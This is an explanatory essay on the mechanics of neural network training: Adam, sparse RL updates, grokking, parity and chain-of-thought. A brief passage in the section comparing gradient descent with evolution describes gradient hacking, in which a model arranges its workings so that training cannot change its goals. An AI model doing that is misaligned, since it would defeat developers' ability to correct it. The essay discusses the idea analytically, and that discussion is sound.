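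In terms of drift and diffusion, the large movements across the valley keep reversing and cancel out, while the small movements along the floor point the same way and add up. Adam takes advantage of this difference by scaling the two parts of the update differently. Song and colleagues calculated an effective learning rate for each part over the first 1,000 steps of the transformer's training. With plain gradient descent, it was 0.01 for both parts. With Adam, it averaged 0.0004 across the valley and 2.66 along the floor.

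Later work supports the result. *BSFA* (2025) found that rescaling the high-curvature part of each update hardly affected training speed, but rescaling the rest changed it markedly. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) repeated the test with several machines that train separately and periodically average their weights, and found that training with only the high-curvature part stalled or diverged. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026) reconciles the 2018 and 2024 findings by deriving the step sizes at which each part of an update is guaranteed to lower the loss.

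A network may still be able to learn in a small subspace if it is the right one. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) identified important directions from the way a network's final weights depend on its starting weights. Restricting training to roughly 750 or 1,000 of these directions did little harm to the final loss. The networks in all these experiments were tiny by current standards, so the numbers may not carry over to language models. But the valley example shows that the direction of a single gradient can be a very misleading guide to where the weights will end up.

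### Does reinforcement learning change only a few weights?

Reinforcement learning uses smaller steps than pretraining and far fewer of them. At a learning rate of 0.000003, 1,400 full steps in the same direction would move a weight by 0.0042, and steps in random directions would move it by about 0.0001. We should therefore expect small changes, but Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) reported in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* that most weights did not change at all.

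Mukherjee and colleagues compared published models before and after reinforcement learning or related preference training, covering ten models and seven algorithms. They counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. By this measure, 68.5 to 96% of the weights were unchanged, compared with only 6 to 15% after supervised fine-tuning on example answers. The changed weights were spread over nearly all parts of the network. In one run they followed closely, 72% of the weights never received an update, 8% received updates that canceled out, and 20% ended up changed.

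They then repeated two training runs from the same starting point but froze every weight that had not changed the first time. More than 90% of the resulting weights matched those from full training, and all were within 0.0001. On a set of math problems, the model trained with frozen weights scored 72.2%, compared with 69.8% for the fully trained one. The frozen weights apparently contributed little to the improvement.

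Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, replied that much of the apparent lack of change comes from rounding. The published models store weights in BF16, a 16-bit format in which the gap between neighboring numbers grows with their size, so a fixed tolerance of 0.00001 can miss real changes in small weights. With a test that accounts for the format, they found that reinforcement learning left 36 to 92% of weights unchanged in a newer set of models. Supervised fine-tuning still left fewer unchanged, at most 19%. Most of the apparent sparsity in reinforcement learning disappeared when they raised the learning rate. They also cite an experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues in which the sparsity mostly disappeared when the weights were stored in a 32-bit format.

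Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, traced the rounding step by step in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. About 99% of the gradients were nonzero, yet each update left about 99% of the BF16 weights unchanged. BF16 rounds away a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight. For a weight of 0.012, that threshold is about 0.00005, or 16 times the paper's learning rate of 0.000003.

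The training software keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of each weight, where the small changes accumulate. Rounding to BF16 hides diffusion for longer than drift, because in this example about 16 full steps in the same direction would cross the threshold, but random steps would need about 250.

The number format affects the count enormously. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, measured the average share of weights that changed per update in a 30-billion-parameter model. For one of the five reinforcement learning methods they tested, the results were:

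| Number format | Weights changed per update |
|---|---|
| FP32 (32-bit) | 99.5% |
| FP16 (16-bit, finer than BF16) | 2.4% |
| BF16 (16-bit) | 0.6% |
| FP8 (8-bit) | 0.07% |

Some of the contrast with supervised fine-tuning may also come from step size rather than the type of training. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) collected the learning rates behind the models that Mukherjee and colleagues had compared. In one model family, the rate was 0.00002 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.0000005 for reinforcement learning, a 40-fold difference. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026), a follow-up by Mukherjee's group, attributes the sparsity to near-zero updates combined with rounding. It also found that plain gradient descent changed fewer weights than AdamW while performing competitively.

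Rounding is probably not the whole explanation. The 32-bit copy accumulates small steps, so rounding more easily explains why a weight looks unchanged after one update than why it looks unchanged after thousands. Zhu and colleagues also compared five runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In one group of weights, the sets of changed weights overlapped by 58%, compared with 43% expected by chance. Part of this excess could be due to rounding, because small weights cross the threshold more easily and all five runs began with the same small weights. *Sparsity Curse (2026)* found that the share of changed weights grew as training continued, and that the updates from two separate runs pointed in almost unrelated directions, so two runs can change many of the same weights but push them in different directions.

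In *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026) offer an explanation for sparse updates that does not depend on rounding. Before training, they estimated how sensitive the model's own answers were to each weight, which is called the Fisher information. They proved that a weight's average gradient can be no larger than the square root of this sensitivity, multiplied by a factor that depends on the training signal. Weights with little influence on the answers therefore tend to get small gradients, whatever the reward.

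Zhang and colleagues tested the idea by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model to solve math problems while freezing all but its most sensitive weights. Training 0.1% of the weights, about 1.7 million, achieved 85% of the improvement from full training, and training 5% achieved 99%. Random subsets of the same size did much worse. Because Zhang and colleagues chose the weights before training, BF16 rounding of the finished model can't explain the result. A small set of weights can therefore be enough for most of the improvement, although other sets might work too. Full training still nudges nearly all the weights at every step.

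## How can small steps build a mechanism that nobody designed?

Small steps can move weights a long way, but they build a mechanism only if the process keeps the changes that help and makes the next change on top of them. This is called cumulative selection. The biologist Richard Dawkins illustrated it in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) with a phrase from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL.

The phrase has 28 characters, each a capital letter or a space, so there are 27²⁸, or about 10⁴⁰, possible strings of that length. A computer generating ten million random strings per second since the universe began would have tried fewer than 10²⁵. Dawkins's program instead made many copies of one random string, with occasional errors, kept the copy closest to the phrase, and repeated the process with that copy. In the run he printed, it reached the phrase after 43 generations.

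Guessing the whole phrase at once is hopeless because the odds for the separate characters multiply. If a search can get one character right and keep it, the numbers of tries add instead. Guessing one character at random takes 27 tries on average, so 28 characters take about 756. This works only with partial credit, where a string with five correct characters scores higher than one with four. If only the complete phrase earned a score, the program would be guessing blindly, and training has the same problem when its target has no usable slope.

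Dawkins warned that his example is misleading in one respect, because it compares every string with a distant ideal and evolution has no such target. Training lies between the two. Engineers fix the loss in advance, but it measures how well the model predicts text, not how close its weights are to a correct set, which nobody has.

### An eye in 1,829 steps

In 1994 the biologists Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger estimated how long evolution would need to turn a flat patch of light-sensitive cells into an eye with a lens. They broke the transformation into changes of 1% in some length, width or protein density, and counted 1,829 of them. Multiplied together, these changes come to 1.01¹⁸²⁹, or about 80 million. If each change had instead added 1% of the original value, the total would be a factor of only 19. (No part of the eye grows 80 million times larger. The figure multiplies together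 changes in many different parts.)

Nilsson and Pelger then assumed that selection produces a change of only 0.005% per generation, which gives about 364,000 generations. This number is, by coincidence, close to the number of updates in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining.

The usual objection is that they assumed a path on which every step helps. *The Evolution of Complex Organs* stresses that their work was a theoretical model, not a simulation, as people sometimes describe it. They laid out a sequence in which each change improves the image and calculated how long it would take. They did not show that mutations would supply each change when it was needed. A later project, *Exploring the Tempo of Eye Evolution through a Web Interface Application*, lets users vary the assumptions. Its preliminary results support the original estimate, though they may be limited because the model covers only the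 eye's geometry. So if such a path existed, the calculation answers the objection that there was too little time.

Finding the next helpful step is easier in neural network training than in evolution, where a helpful mutation has to arise first. Training can compute the step from the gradient. As long as the gradient isn't zero, a small enough step against it lowers the loss on that batch, although a series of such steps won't necessarily lead anywhere good.

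### Why the gradient is cheap

The computer can find that improvement without testing each weight separately because backpropagation, the backward pass through the calculation, reuses intermediate results.

Suppose a model multiplies its input by three weights in turn. The input is 2 and the weights are 3, 4 and 5, so the successive values are 6, 24 and 120. We want to know how fast the output changes as each weight changes, and it is easiest to start from the end:

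- The last weight multiplies 24, so its slope is 24.
- Any change in the 24 reaches the output multiplied by 5. The middle weight multiplies 6, so its slope is 5 × 6 = 30.
- Any change in the 6 reaches the output multiplied by 5 × 4 = 20. The first weight multiplies 2, so its slope is 20 × 2 = 40.

Raising the first weight from 3 to 3.01 confirms the last result, since the output rises from 120 to 120.4.

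Each line needs two multiplications, one to get the slope and one to carry the running product back to the previous weight. With 1,000 weights in a row, a prediction takes 1,000 multiplications and the backward pass takes about 2,000. Testing the weights one at a time would take 1,000 predictions, or a million multiplications. The proportions are about the same in a language model, so the prediction and backward pass together take about three times as much computation as the prediction alone. For a model with 1.6 trillion weights, testing each one separately would take roughly 500 billion times as much computation as the prediction and backward pass together.

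A random mutation can change all of a network's weights at once, so a search by mutation doesn't have to test them one by one. Whitelam (2026), in *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?*, analyzed one of the simplest such searches. The computer makes several copies of a network, adds a small random number to every weight in each copy, and keeps the best copy if it does at least as well as the original. When the mutations are small enough, this search follows the gradient on average without calculating it. Whitelam checked the result on a network of 241 weights that learned part of a sine curve. The average loss over 480 runs closely followed that of gradient descent until the slope became too small relative to the mutations.

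Random search wastes most of each step. With a trillion weights, typically only about a millionth of a random step's length lies along the gradient, and the rest is perpendicular to it. Researchers have therefore often assumed that random search slows down in proportion to the number of weights.

Whitelam argues that this is too pessimistic for neural networks. Sideways movement does harm only where the loss curves upward, and a network's loss curves strongly in only a few directions. With one mutated copy per generation, Whitelam estimates the slowdown relative to gradient descent as 2π times the sum of all the curvatures divided by the largest one. If we rank the directions by curvature, the k-th curvature is roughly proportional to 1/kᵃ, with the exponent a between about 0.8 and 1.3 in many networks. For a trillion weights, the formula gives:

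| Exponent a | Estimated slowdown |
|---|---|
| 0 (equal curvature in every direction) | 6 trillion |
| 0.8 | 7,900 |
| 1.0 | 180 |
| 1.3 | 25 |

Whitelam calls this a plausible scaling argument, not a proof, because it assumes a bowl-shaped loss with fixed curvature. Its estimate of progress also applies only near the current weights, and the sharply curved directions that limit step size may contribute little to progress over a whole run. Even so, the results suggest that the number of weights is a poor measure of how hard the search is. Larger populations don't help much, since making 1,000 copies instead of one takes 1,000 times as much computation but increases progress per generation by at most about nine times.

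### How much selection can achieve in one generation

Biologists have measured the power of selection in bits, where one bit halves the number of possibilities. If half of all offspring fail to reproduce, selection can supply about one bit. If two parents have 16 children and only two reproduce, it can supply three bits. The geneticist Motoo Kimura argued in 1961 for a limit of about one bit per generation.

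Yudkowsky applied this limit to mammals in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* and concluded that the meaningful part of the human genome must fit into 25 megabytes. He largely withdrew that conclusion in an addendum, reporting that his own simulation didn't match the argument and suggesting that readers not cite the calculation. He still thought that about one bit per generation agreed with the observed pace of evolution.

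The physicist David MacKay reached a much higher figure for species that reproduce sexually. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) describes his model and disputes it. In the model, a genome is a list of G sites, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. A population gains about one bit per generation with mutation alone, but it can gain on the order of √G bits per generation when offspring inherit a mix of their parents' genes.

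Suppose a genome has G = 10,000 sites. Random genomes have about 5,000 good sites, give or take 50, and removing the half of the population with fewer good sites raises the average by about 40. Mixing the survivors' genes then restores most of the variation, so the next generation can gain a similar amount. Worden, whose 1995 limit was typically a few bits per generation at most, objects that fitness is not a sum over sites. If a chain of chemical reactions needs all its enzymes, one bad enzyme can cancel the benefit of all the good ones.

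Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general bound, proportional to the size of the population and to a measure of how much fitness varies within it. They found that Kimura and Worden had reached stricter limits by using deterministic models, which resemble very strong selection. Per unit of fitness variation, strong selection can yield as little as one bit, while weak selection can yield up to as many bits as there are individuals.

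In one simulation of weak selection, with 40 individuals and 1,000 sites, selection shifted each site only slightly from where chance would have left it, but together the sites stored about 88 bits of information. Small changes to many weights during training add up in the same way.

Each training step has far more information available than a generation of evolution does. MacKay's formula gives around 10,000 bits per generation for a genome of 100 million bits, which is Worden's figure for humans. That is thousands of times less than the 41 million unpredicted bits in one of Instella-MoE's pretraining batches. The comparison is loose because the 41 million bits are the information available in the text, while the biological figures are what a population can gain. But it is still a good reason not to treat 350,000 updates as equivalent to 350,000 generations.

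### Is training a kind of evolution?

In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman argues that training resembles evolution more than it resembles a person's learning. Training and evolution are both slow, use enormous amounts of experience, and improve a score through small local changes. In this view, human learning corresponds to in-context learning, in which a trained model picks up a task from its prompt without any change to its weights. Buckman adds that, under a few assumptions, the average evolutionary change follows the gradient of fitness, and that backpropagation calculates the same change far more efficiently.

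Oliver Sourbut worked out conditions under which this equivalence holds, according to *Genes did misalignment first*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. In the basic version, what counts as fit never changes, and mutations are extremely small and equally likely in every direction. Real evolution meets neither condition, because predators, rivals and climates keep changing what counts as fit, and mutations come in discrete sizes. The essay describes recombination, the mixing of parents' genes, as the biggest difference. Sourbut had already extended the argument to populations with recombination, but only if mutations stay tiny and what counts as fit stays fixed.

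The randomness in Sourbut's model also comes from mutations with no preferred direction, whereas in training it comes from the choice of text, so an unusual batch can push thousands of related weights in a coordinated way. The two processes can therefore end up in different places even if they follow the same slope on average.

*Gradient descent is not just more efficient genetic algorithms* (2021), by a researcher who writes as leogao, gives an example in which gradient descent and genetic algorithms behave quite differently. In the example, a network has two identical modules and a component that ruins the output whenever the modules disagree. A random mutation will almost never change both modules in the same way, so selection preserves them as they are, whereas gradient descent changes both together. This matters for a worry called gradient hacking, in which a model arranges its own workings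 so that training cannot alter its goals. Duplicating the goal might protect it from mutations but would not protect it from gradient descent.

Gradient descent can improve two interdependent modules together even when changing only one would increase the loss. Suppose the modules are two numbers, a and b, which both start at 1, and the loss is (a + b − 6)² + 1000(a − b)². The first term rewards a sum of 6, and the second heavily penalizes any difference. The loss starts at 16. The second term's gradient is zero when a and b are equal, so the total gradient is −8 for each, and a learning rate of 0.01 moves both to 1.08. The loss falls to 14.7. A mutation that moved only a to 1.08 would raise the loss to 21.8, and selection would reject it.

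If the mutation moved a by only 0.001, however, the loss would fall slightly, to 15.99, and selection would keep the mutation. The mathematical equivalence is compatible with leogao's counterexample because it describes extremely small mutations, while the counterexample depends on mutations large enough to trigger the penalty.

The analogy is most disputed when it is applied to developers. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another page from the companion site to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that people who train AI play the role of natural selection, not of an engineer. Its example is a squirrel that hoards nuts without knowing about winter. Selection favored the instinct because it worked, and the page predicts that gradient descent will likewise give AI systems drives that only roughly match what their developers wanted.

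Training differs from natural selection because developers shape it deliberately. They choose the text, write the scoring rules, test intermediate versions and change course when they dislike the results. NVIDIA made a small choice of this kind when it removed prompts that a model already answered correctly, and DeepSeek made a larger one when it used specialist models as teachers. Animal breeding may be a closer comparison. Breeders decide which traits to favor and can achieve remarkable results, but for most of history they knew nothing about genes, and some traits they bred for came with others they did not want.

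The breeding comparison supports the page's most defensible point, that developers select for behavior without specifying the mechanism behind it. It gives less support to the prediction that the resulting goals will be alien to us, because that depends on which mechanisms training finds. Researchers have fully described the mechanism in a few small networks, but nobody can yet do so for most behavior of large models.

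### A network that learned to add on a circle

In the best-known case, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer on addition modulo 113. This works like addition on a clock with 113 hours, which starts again from zero when a sum reaches 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network had one layer and roughly 227,000 weights. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4.

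There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The researchers trained the network on a random 30% of them, about 3,830 pairs, and kept the rest for testing. Every update used all the training pairs. The researchers chose the network's architecture, the data, the loss and the optimizer, but did not tell the network how to add.

Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network turns numbers into angles. We can picture each number from 0 to 112 as a position on a circle, with neighbors 360/113, or about 3.19, degrees apart. The number 100 is then at 318.6 degrees and 50 is at 159.3. Adding the angles gives 477.9 degrees. Because a full turn leads back to the same position, this is equivalent to 117.9 degrees, the position of 37, just as counting past 112 starts again from zero.

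The network represents an angle by its sine and cosine, and it carries out the method in three stages:

1. Its input table converts a and b into the sines and cosines of the angles wa and wb, where w is the angle between neighboring numbers.
2. The middle of the network combines them using identities from school trigonometry, such as cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, the output stage computes cos(w(a + b − c)). This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.

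A single circle would barely separate the right answer, which would score 1, from the closest wrong answer, which would score 0.998. The network used five circles, on which the angle between consecutive numbers was 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times the basic 3.19 degrees. Different wrong answers land close to the right one on each circle, so if we add the five cosines with equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores above 2.6.

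### How the researchers found the mechanism

Nanda and colleagues noticed that activity inside the network rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased. They then used a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves of different frequencies. The input table contained only six significant frequencies, and the later parts of the network mainly used five of them.

The regular waves could have been a side effect, so the researchers checked whether the network performed the calculation they had inferred. The last stage uses the activity of the 512 units in the middle of the network along only ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The predicted sines and cosines of a + b accounted for 93 to 98% of the variation in the signals along these directions. Most units also dealt with only one frequency. For 433 of the 512, a simple formula in sines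 and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the unit's activity.

The strongest evidence came from altering the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made performance clearly worse. Removing everything except the five cut the loss by 70%, which suggests that the rest was mostly leftover noise. Blocking the ten directions raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

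This explanation of a trained network is unusually complete, but it took a lot of manual work, and mathematicians already understood the task thoroughly. A large language model contains many more mechanisms for much harder tasks. The example shows that gradient descent can build a precise method that nobody specified, but some of what a large model does may not have such a neat explanation.

### Progress before the sudden jump

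The network learned its training pairs quickly, but its accuracy on the other pairs, the test accuracy, stayed low for thousands of updates and then rose to nearly 100% at around 10,000. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. An observer who saw only test accuracy might have concluded that thousands of updates achieved nothing and that the network then learned the solution suddenly.

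Nanda and colleagues used their knowledge of the mechanism to look for earlier progress. One measure, the restricted loss, keeps only the five important frequencies in the output, so it falls as the circle method improves. The other, the excluded loss, removes those frequencies and tests the network on its training pairs. It rises as the network comes to depend on the circle method and less on memorized answers. The two measures divided training into three phases:

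| Updates | Phase | Observations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Memorization | The training loss falls, and the five frequencies play no part |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Circuit formation | The restricted loss begins to fall and the excluded loss rises, but the test loss stays flat |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Cleanup | The weights shrink sharply, and the test loss suddenly drops |

The network had therefore built most of the mechanism before its test accuracy jumped. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends this research to other mathematical operations, attributes the delay to the memorized answers, which acted as noise on unfamiliar pairs. The general method could produce correct answers reliably only after that noise had faded.

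Weight decay appears to drive the change. In Nanda and colleagues' setup, it removed 0.1% of every weight at each update. At that rate, a weight shrinks to about a quarter of its original value after 1,400 updates unless gradients keep restoring it. Remembering thousands of separate answers takes larger weights than using one method that covers them all, so the decay favors the general method. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) develops this account. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks in the 2023 experiments never generalized.

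This setup repeats its data far more than language-model pretraining does. By update 14,000, the network had seen each of its 3,830 training pairs 14,000 times, or almost 54 million presentations in total. When Nanda and colleagues gave it enough different pairs, the delay disappeared, and the training and test losses fell together. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) instead tries to shorten the delay by restricting the network's internal geometry so that it has less freedom to memorize.

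Nobody could have used the restricted loss to forecast this jump, because calculating it requires knowing which five frequencies the finished network will use. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they had no general way to predict when such a jump would happen. Their result shows that a sudden gain can have gradual causes, but they found those causes only after training had finished.

### Other networks, other methods

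Later research found that networks don't all add in the same way. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews competing accounts in which one-layer transformers trained on modular addition use between three and eight frequencies, while simpler networks without attention (the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens) use about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, which would be 56 for 113 numbers. Changing the training settings can also lead to a different mechanism. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention can use methods that don't rely on the trigonometric identities.

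The 2025 paper proposes a single abstract algorithm that would cover these cases. Another approach explains why the waves are useful by proving that one such solution maximizes the margin, which is the gap between the score of the right answer and that of the highest-scoring wrong answer. These accounts need not conflict, because two networks can differ in detail while sharing a more general method. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features and the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that had learned modular addition from pictures, so the waves are not limited to transformers that read symbols.

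Multiplication was harder to explain. Networks learned it with the same delayed jump, but the Fourier transform showed a confusing mixture of all frequencies, and researchers suspected a messier method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the confusion to the choice of tool. The network turns multiplication into addition using discrete logarithms, which replace each number with the power of some fixed number that gives it. For example, 3² leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, and 3³ leaves 6. To multiply 2 by 6, we add the exponents to get 3⁵, which leaves 5, the same remainder as 12. Arranging the numbers by exponent for the analysis left only a few frequencies, and the units fell into clear groups as they had for addition.

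## What stays out of reach however many updates are made?

A string of 100 bits (zeros or ones) has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible values, roughly two trillion times the 6 × 10¹⁷ weight changes in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining. Even 60 bits give more possible values than there were weight changes, and each further bit doubles the number. Training can find good answers among this many possibilities only when the loss slopes toward better answers, so the claim that enough updates can learn anything fails first on tasks with no such slope.

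### A task with no partial credit

The standard example is parity. Someone chooses certain positions in a string of bits, and the task is to say whether the number of ones in those positions is odd. The learner is given many strings with their correct answers, but not the chosen positions. In this table the strings have three bits, and the chosen positions are 1 and 3.

| String | Correct answer: odd? | Guess from position 1 only | Guess from all three positions |
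|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | no | no | no |
| 001 | yes | no | yes |
| 010 | no | no | yes |
| 011 | yes | no | no |
| 100 | yes | yes | yes |
| 101 | no | yes | no |
| 110 | yes | yes | no |
| 111 | no | yes | yes |

Each guess is wrong about only one position, yet gives the right answer for exactly four of the eight strings, no better than a coin toss. For strings of any length, every wrong set of positions gives the right answer for exactly half the strings. So with parity, unlike in Dawkins's program, a guess that is right about 99 of 100 positions scores no better than one that is right about none.

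A neural network doesn't guess whole sets of positions, so its gradient may carry a little information about which positions count. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) proves a limit on how much the gradient would differ if other positions counted. On average over all possible sets, the squared difference from the mean gradient is at most G²/2ᵈ, where d is the number of bits and G is the typical size of the gradient of the model's output. For 100 bits, the gradient varies by only about G/10¹⁵, which is far finer than the roughly seven significant digits that an ordinary 32-bit number records.

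The bound holds for any architecture, so adding layers doesn't help. Larger batches don't help either. Random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples, so detecting a signal of one part in 10¹⁵ would require averaging over about 10³⁰ examples. In the experiment that accompanied the proof, a network with one hidden layer learned short parities, but at around 30 bits its accuracy never rose above chance.

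### How firm is this limit?

The examples contain all the information a learner needs. In the three-bit case, the answers for 100, 010 and 001 show which positions count. In general, each example is an equation, and Gaussian elimination, the school method for simultaneous equations, finds the hidden positions from about as many examples as there are bits. A short conventional program can therefore solve a 100-bit parity easily. Gradient descent fails because it averages over the examples, which loses the information that the program gets by combining them.

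Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, point out two weaknesses in the classic proofs that parities are hard to learn. These proofs allow the gradients to contain tiny errors chosen in the worst possible way, and they show only that every algorithm must fail on some parity, not that any particular parity is hard. Shoshani and Shamir avoid both problems for a network with one hidden layer, random starting weights and random noise in each update. They show that the number of updates needed grows exponentially with the number of relevant bits, even when the target is fixed in advance, such as the parity of all the bits. The difficulty is in finding the right weights, because a network with just one more hidden unit than there are relevant bits can represent the answer.

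The limit applies to ordinary networks with ordinary training, but specially built networks can avoid it. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that gradient descent can learn parities with small batches and carefully constructed starting weights. According to *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021), training can simulate any algorithm that learns from examples if the gradients are precise enough for the batch size. Shoshani and Shamir call such networks contrived, since they amount to a general-purpose computer running Gaussian elimination.

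Similar arguments about other tasks have turned out too pessimistic. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* describes a problem with d input numbers where the standard theory predicted that about d² examples would be needed, but gradient methods need only about d. With 1,000 inputs, they need about a thousand examples instead of a million.

### When only a few bits matter

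Parity becomes learnable when it depends on only a few bits. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of network on strings of 10 to 30 bits, of which only two to four were relevant. With suitable settings, all of them solved the task within 100,000 updates in at least some runs. The number of updates needed grew roughly as a power of the string's length, with an exponent proportional to the number of relevant bits. If the exponent equals that number, doubling the length multiplies the updates by 8 for three relevant bits and by about 1,000 for ten.

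These cases have a slope because a network's units aren't parities themselves. A unit that switches on when most of its inputs are ones is faintly correlated with the parity of a few of them, so the gradient differs slightly at the relevant positions. Barak and colleagues calculated that the difference for such a unit is about n^(−(k−1)/2), where n is the length of the string and k is the number of relevant bits. If three bits out of 100 are relevant, the difference is around one part in 100, and detecting it takes on the order of 10,000 examples. If 11 are relevant, the difference is around one part in 10 billion, and detecting it takes about 10²⁰ examples.

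The loss stayed flat for most of training and then fell suddenly, as it did in the network that learned modular addition. During the plateau, the weights were moving steadily in the right direction. If training had been a random search that eventually got lucky, some runs would have succeeded almost at once, but none did in a million trials. Wider networks learned faster only up to a point, so adding parameters could not fully make up for a weak gradient.

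If some of the training answers are wrong, Gaussian elimination no longer works. Researchers believe every algorithm then needs a number of steps that grows in this way, but nobody had proved it when Barak and colleagues wrote.

### Showing the steps

Intermediate steps can make even a long parity easy to learn. Suppose positions 2, 5, 6 and 9 count, and the bits there are 1, 1, 0 and 1. The training text gives the running parity after each of these bits (1, 0, 0, 1) instead of only the final answer. Each entry depends on only two bits, the previous entry and one bit of the string. This splits a task that has no usable slope into small tasks that do.

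*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022) proved that such labels reduce the number of updates needed from exponential in the length of the string to polynomial (a fixed power of the length). Kim and Suzuki showed in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) that a simplified transformer can then learn any parity in a single update. Their transformer had a built-in component that computes the parity of two bits, so it only had to learn which bits to combine.

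Kim and Suzuki also ran an experiment with 64-bit strings in which only 32 of the bits affected the answer. A model trained on final answers alone made no progress in 350 passes through 100,000 examples. A model that received the correct earlier steps during training solved the task. When the model had to build on its own earlier steps, errors accumulated and it failed, unless an extra check stopped it from continuing after an uninformative step.

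Showing the steps can also reduce the amount of data needed. For parity, *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (2024) found that transformers trained with written steps need exponentially fewer examples. But this advantage is not a general law. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) reports that when each step is fully determined by the previous ones, the number of examples needed with written steps does not grow with the length of the chain. When the steps involve chance, no such comparison holds for every task at equal accuracy.

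A model can even learn to do without the steps afterward. *Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a simplified transformer can learn a parity from written steps and then keep solving it as training removes the steps one at a time, until it answers directly. Direct training could not have taught it to do this in a practical number of updates. Suitable weights existed all along, and the steps let training reach them. However, in related experiments on counting tasks, models that had absorbed the steps were much less reliable on unusual inputs than models that still wrote them out.

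### What this implies for reasoning data

A lot of human writing gives conclusions without the work behind them, so it matters how much worked reasoning the training data must contain. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to compute the parity of 50 bits. A quarter of the training examples showed the steps, and the rest gave only the answer. After about 10 million examples, the models' most probable responses were still no better than chance. But the models had learned the method, and when they sampled their responses at random, they wrote out correct steps about a quarter of the time and guessed otherwise. Reinforcement learning then raised their accuracy to 100% within a small number of updates.

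A simple calculation shows why the change is fast. Suppose a share p of the responses show the steps and are always right, while the rest are guesses and are right half the time. If each round of training keeps only the correct responses, the share with steps rises from p to 2p/(1 + p). Once this share passes one third, the most probable response includes the steps. That takes one round if the share starts at 25%, since it rises to 40%, and six rounds if it starts at 1%.

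Rare worked examples can therefore be enough, but only if the model learns from them before reinforcement learning starts. In a harder test with seven-digit multiplication, where 10% of the examples showed the work, the models never learned the method in pretraining, so reinforcement learning had nothing to amplify. The approach worked better on ordinary school math problems, where a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had seen worked solutions for only 5% of its fine-tuning problems quickly matched one that had seen them for all.

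Rewarding only final answers can reinforce faulty reasoning. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) notes that in parity problems, a chain of reasoning that uses a wrong bit still ends in the right answer half the time. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, proved that final-answer rewards can teach a simple transformer to follow a path through a network step by step, provided that enough of the training problems need only a few steps. Without those easy problems, learning became infeasible.

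These results are also a reason to distrust limits on next-word prediction inferred from one model's failures. GPT-4 was known for struggling to multiply four-digit numbers without a calculator, but Tsilivis and colleagues trained far smaller models to multiply five-digit numbers, using examples that all showed the grade-school method.

### What a single pass cannot compute

Other tasks are out of reach because no setting of the weights would solve them in one pass. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of dependent steps before it produces a token. Each token it writes gives it another pass. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a model's written reasoning is replaced with filler, its accuracy can't exceed that of the best circuit of fixed depth, however the model was trained.

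They tested this on a task equivalent to tracking an object with 60 possible orientations through a series of rotations. The order of the rotations matters, so counting them is not enough. Small transformers that wrote down each intermediate orientation were always right, even after 128 rotations. When filler replaced these steps, the transformers scored 1.5 to 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected by chance.

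He and colleagues also trained models to answer without writing anything, and gave them the correct orientation at every position during training. Models with two layers kept track of about 8 rotations, those with four about 30, and those with eight about 110. More updates would not remove this kind of limit, but adding layers raises it, and letting the model write out its steps removes it. Anyone who claims that transformers can't do something should therefore specify whether the models may write out their reasoning.

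### How much fits in the weights?

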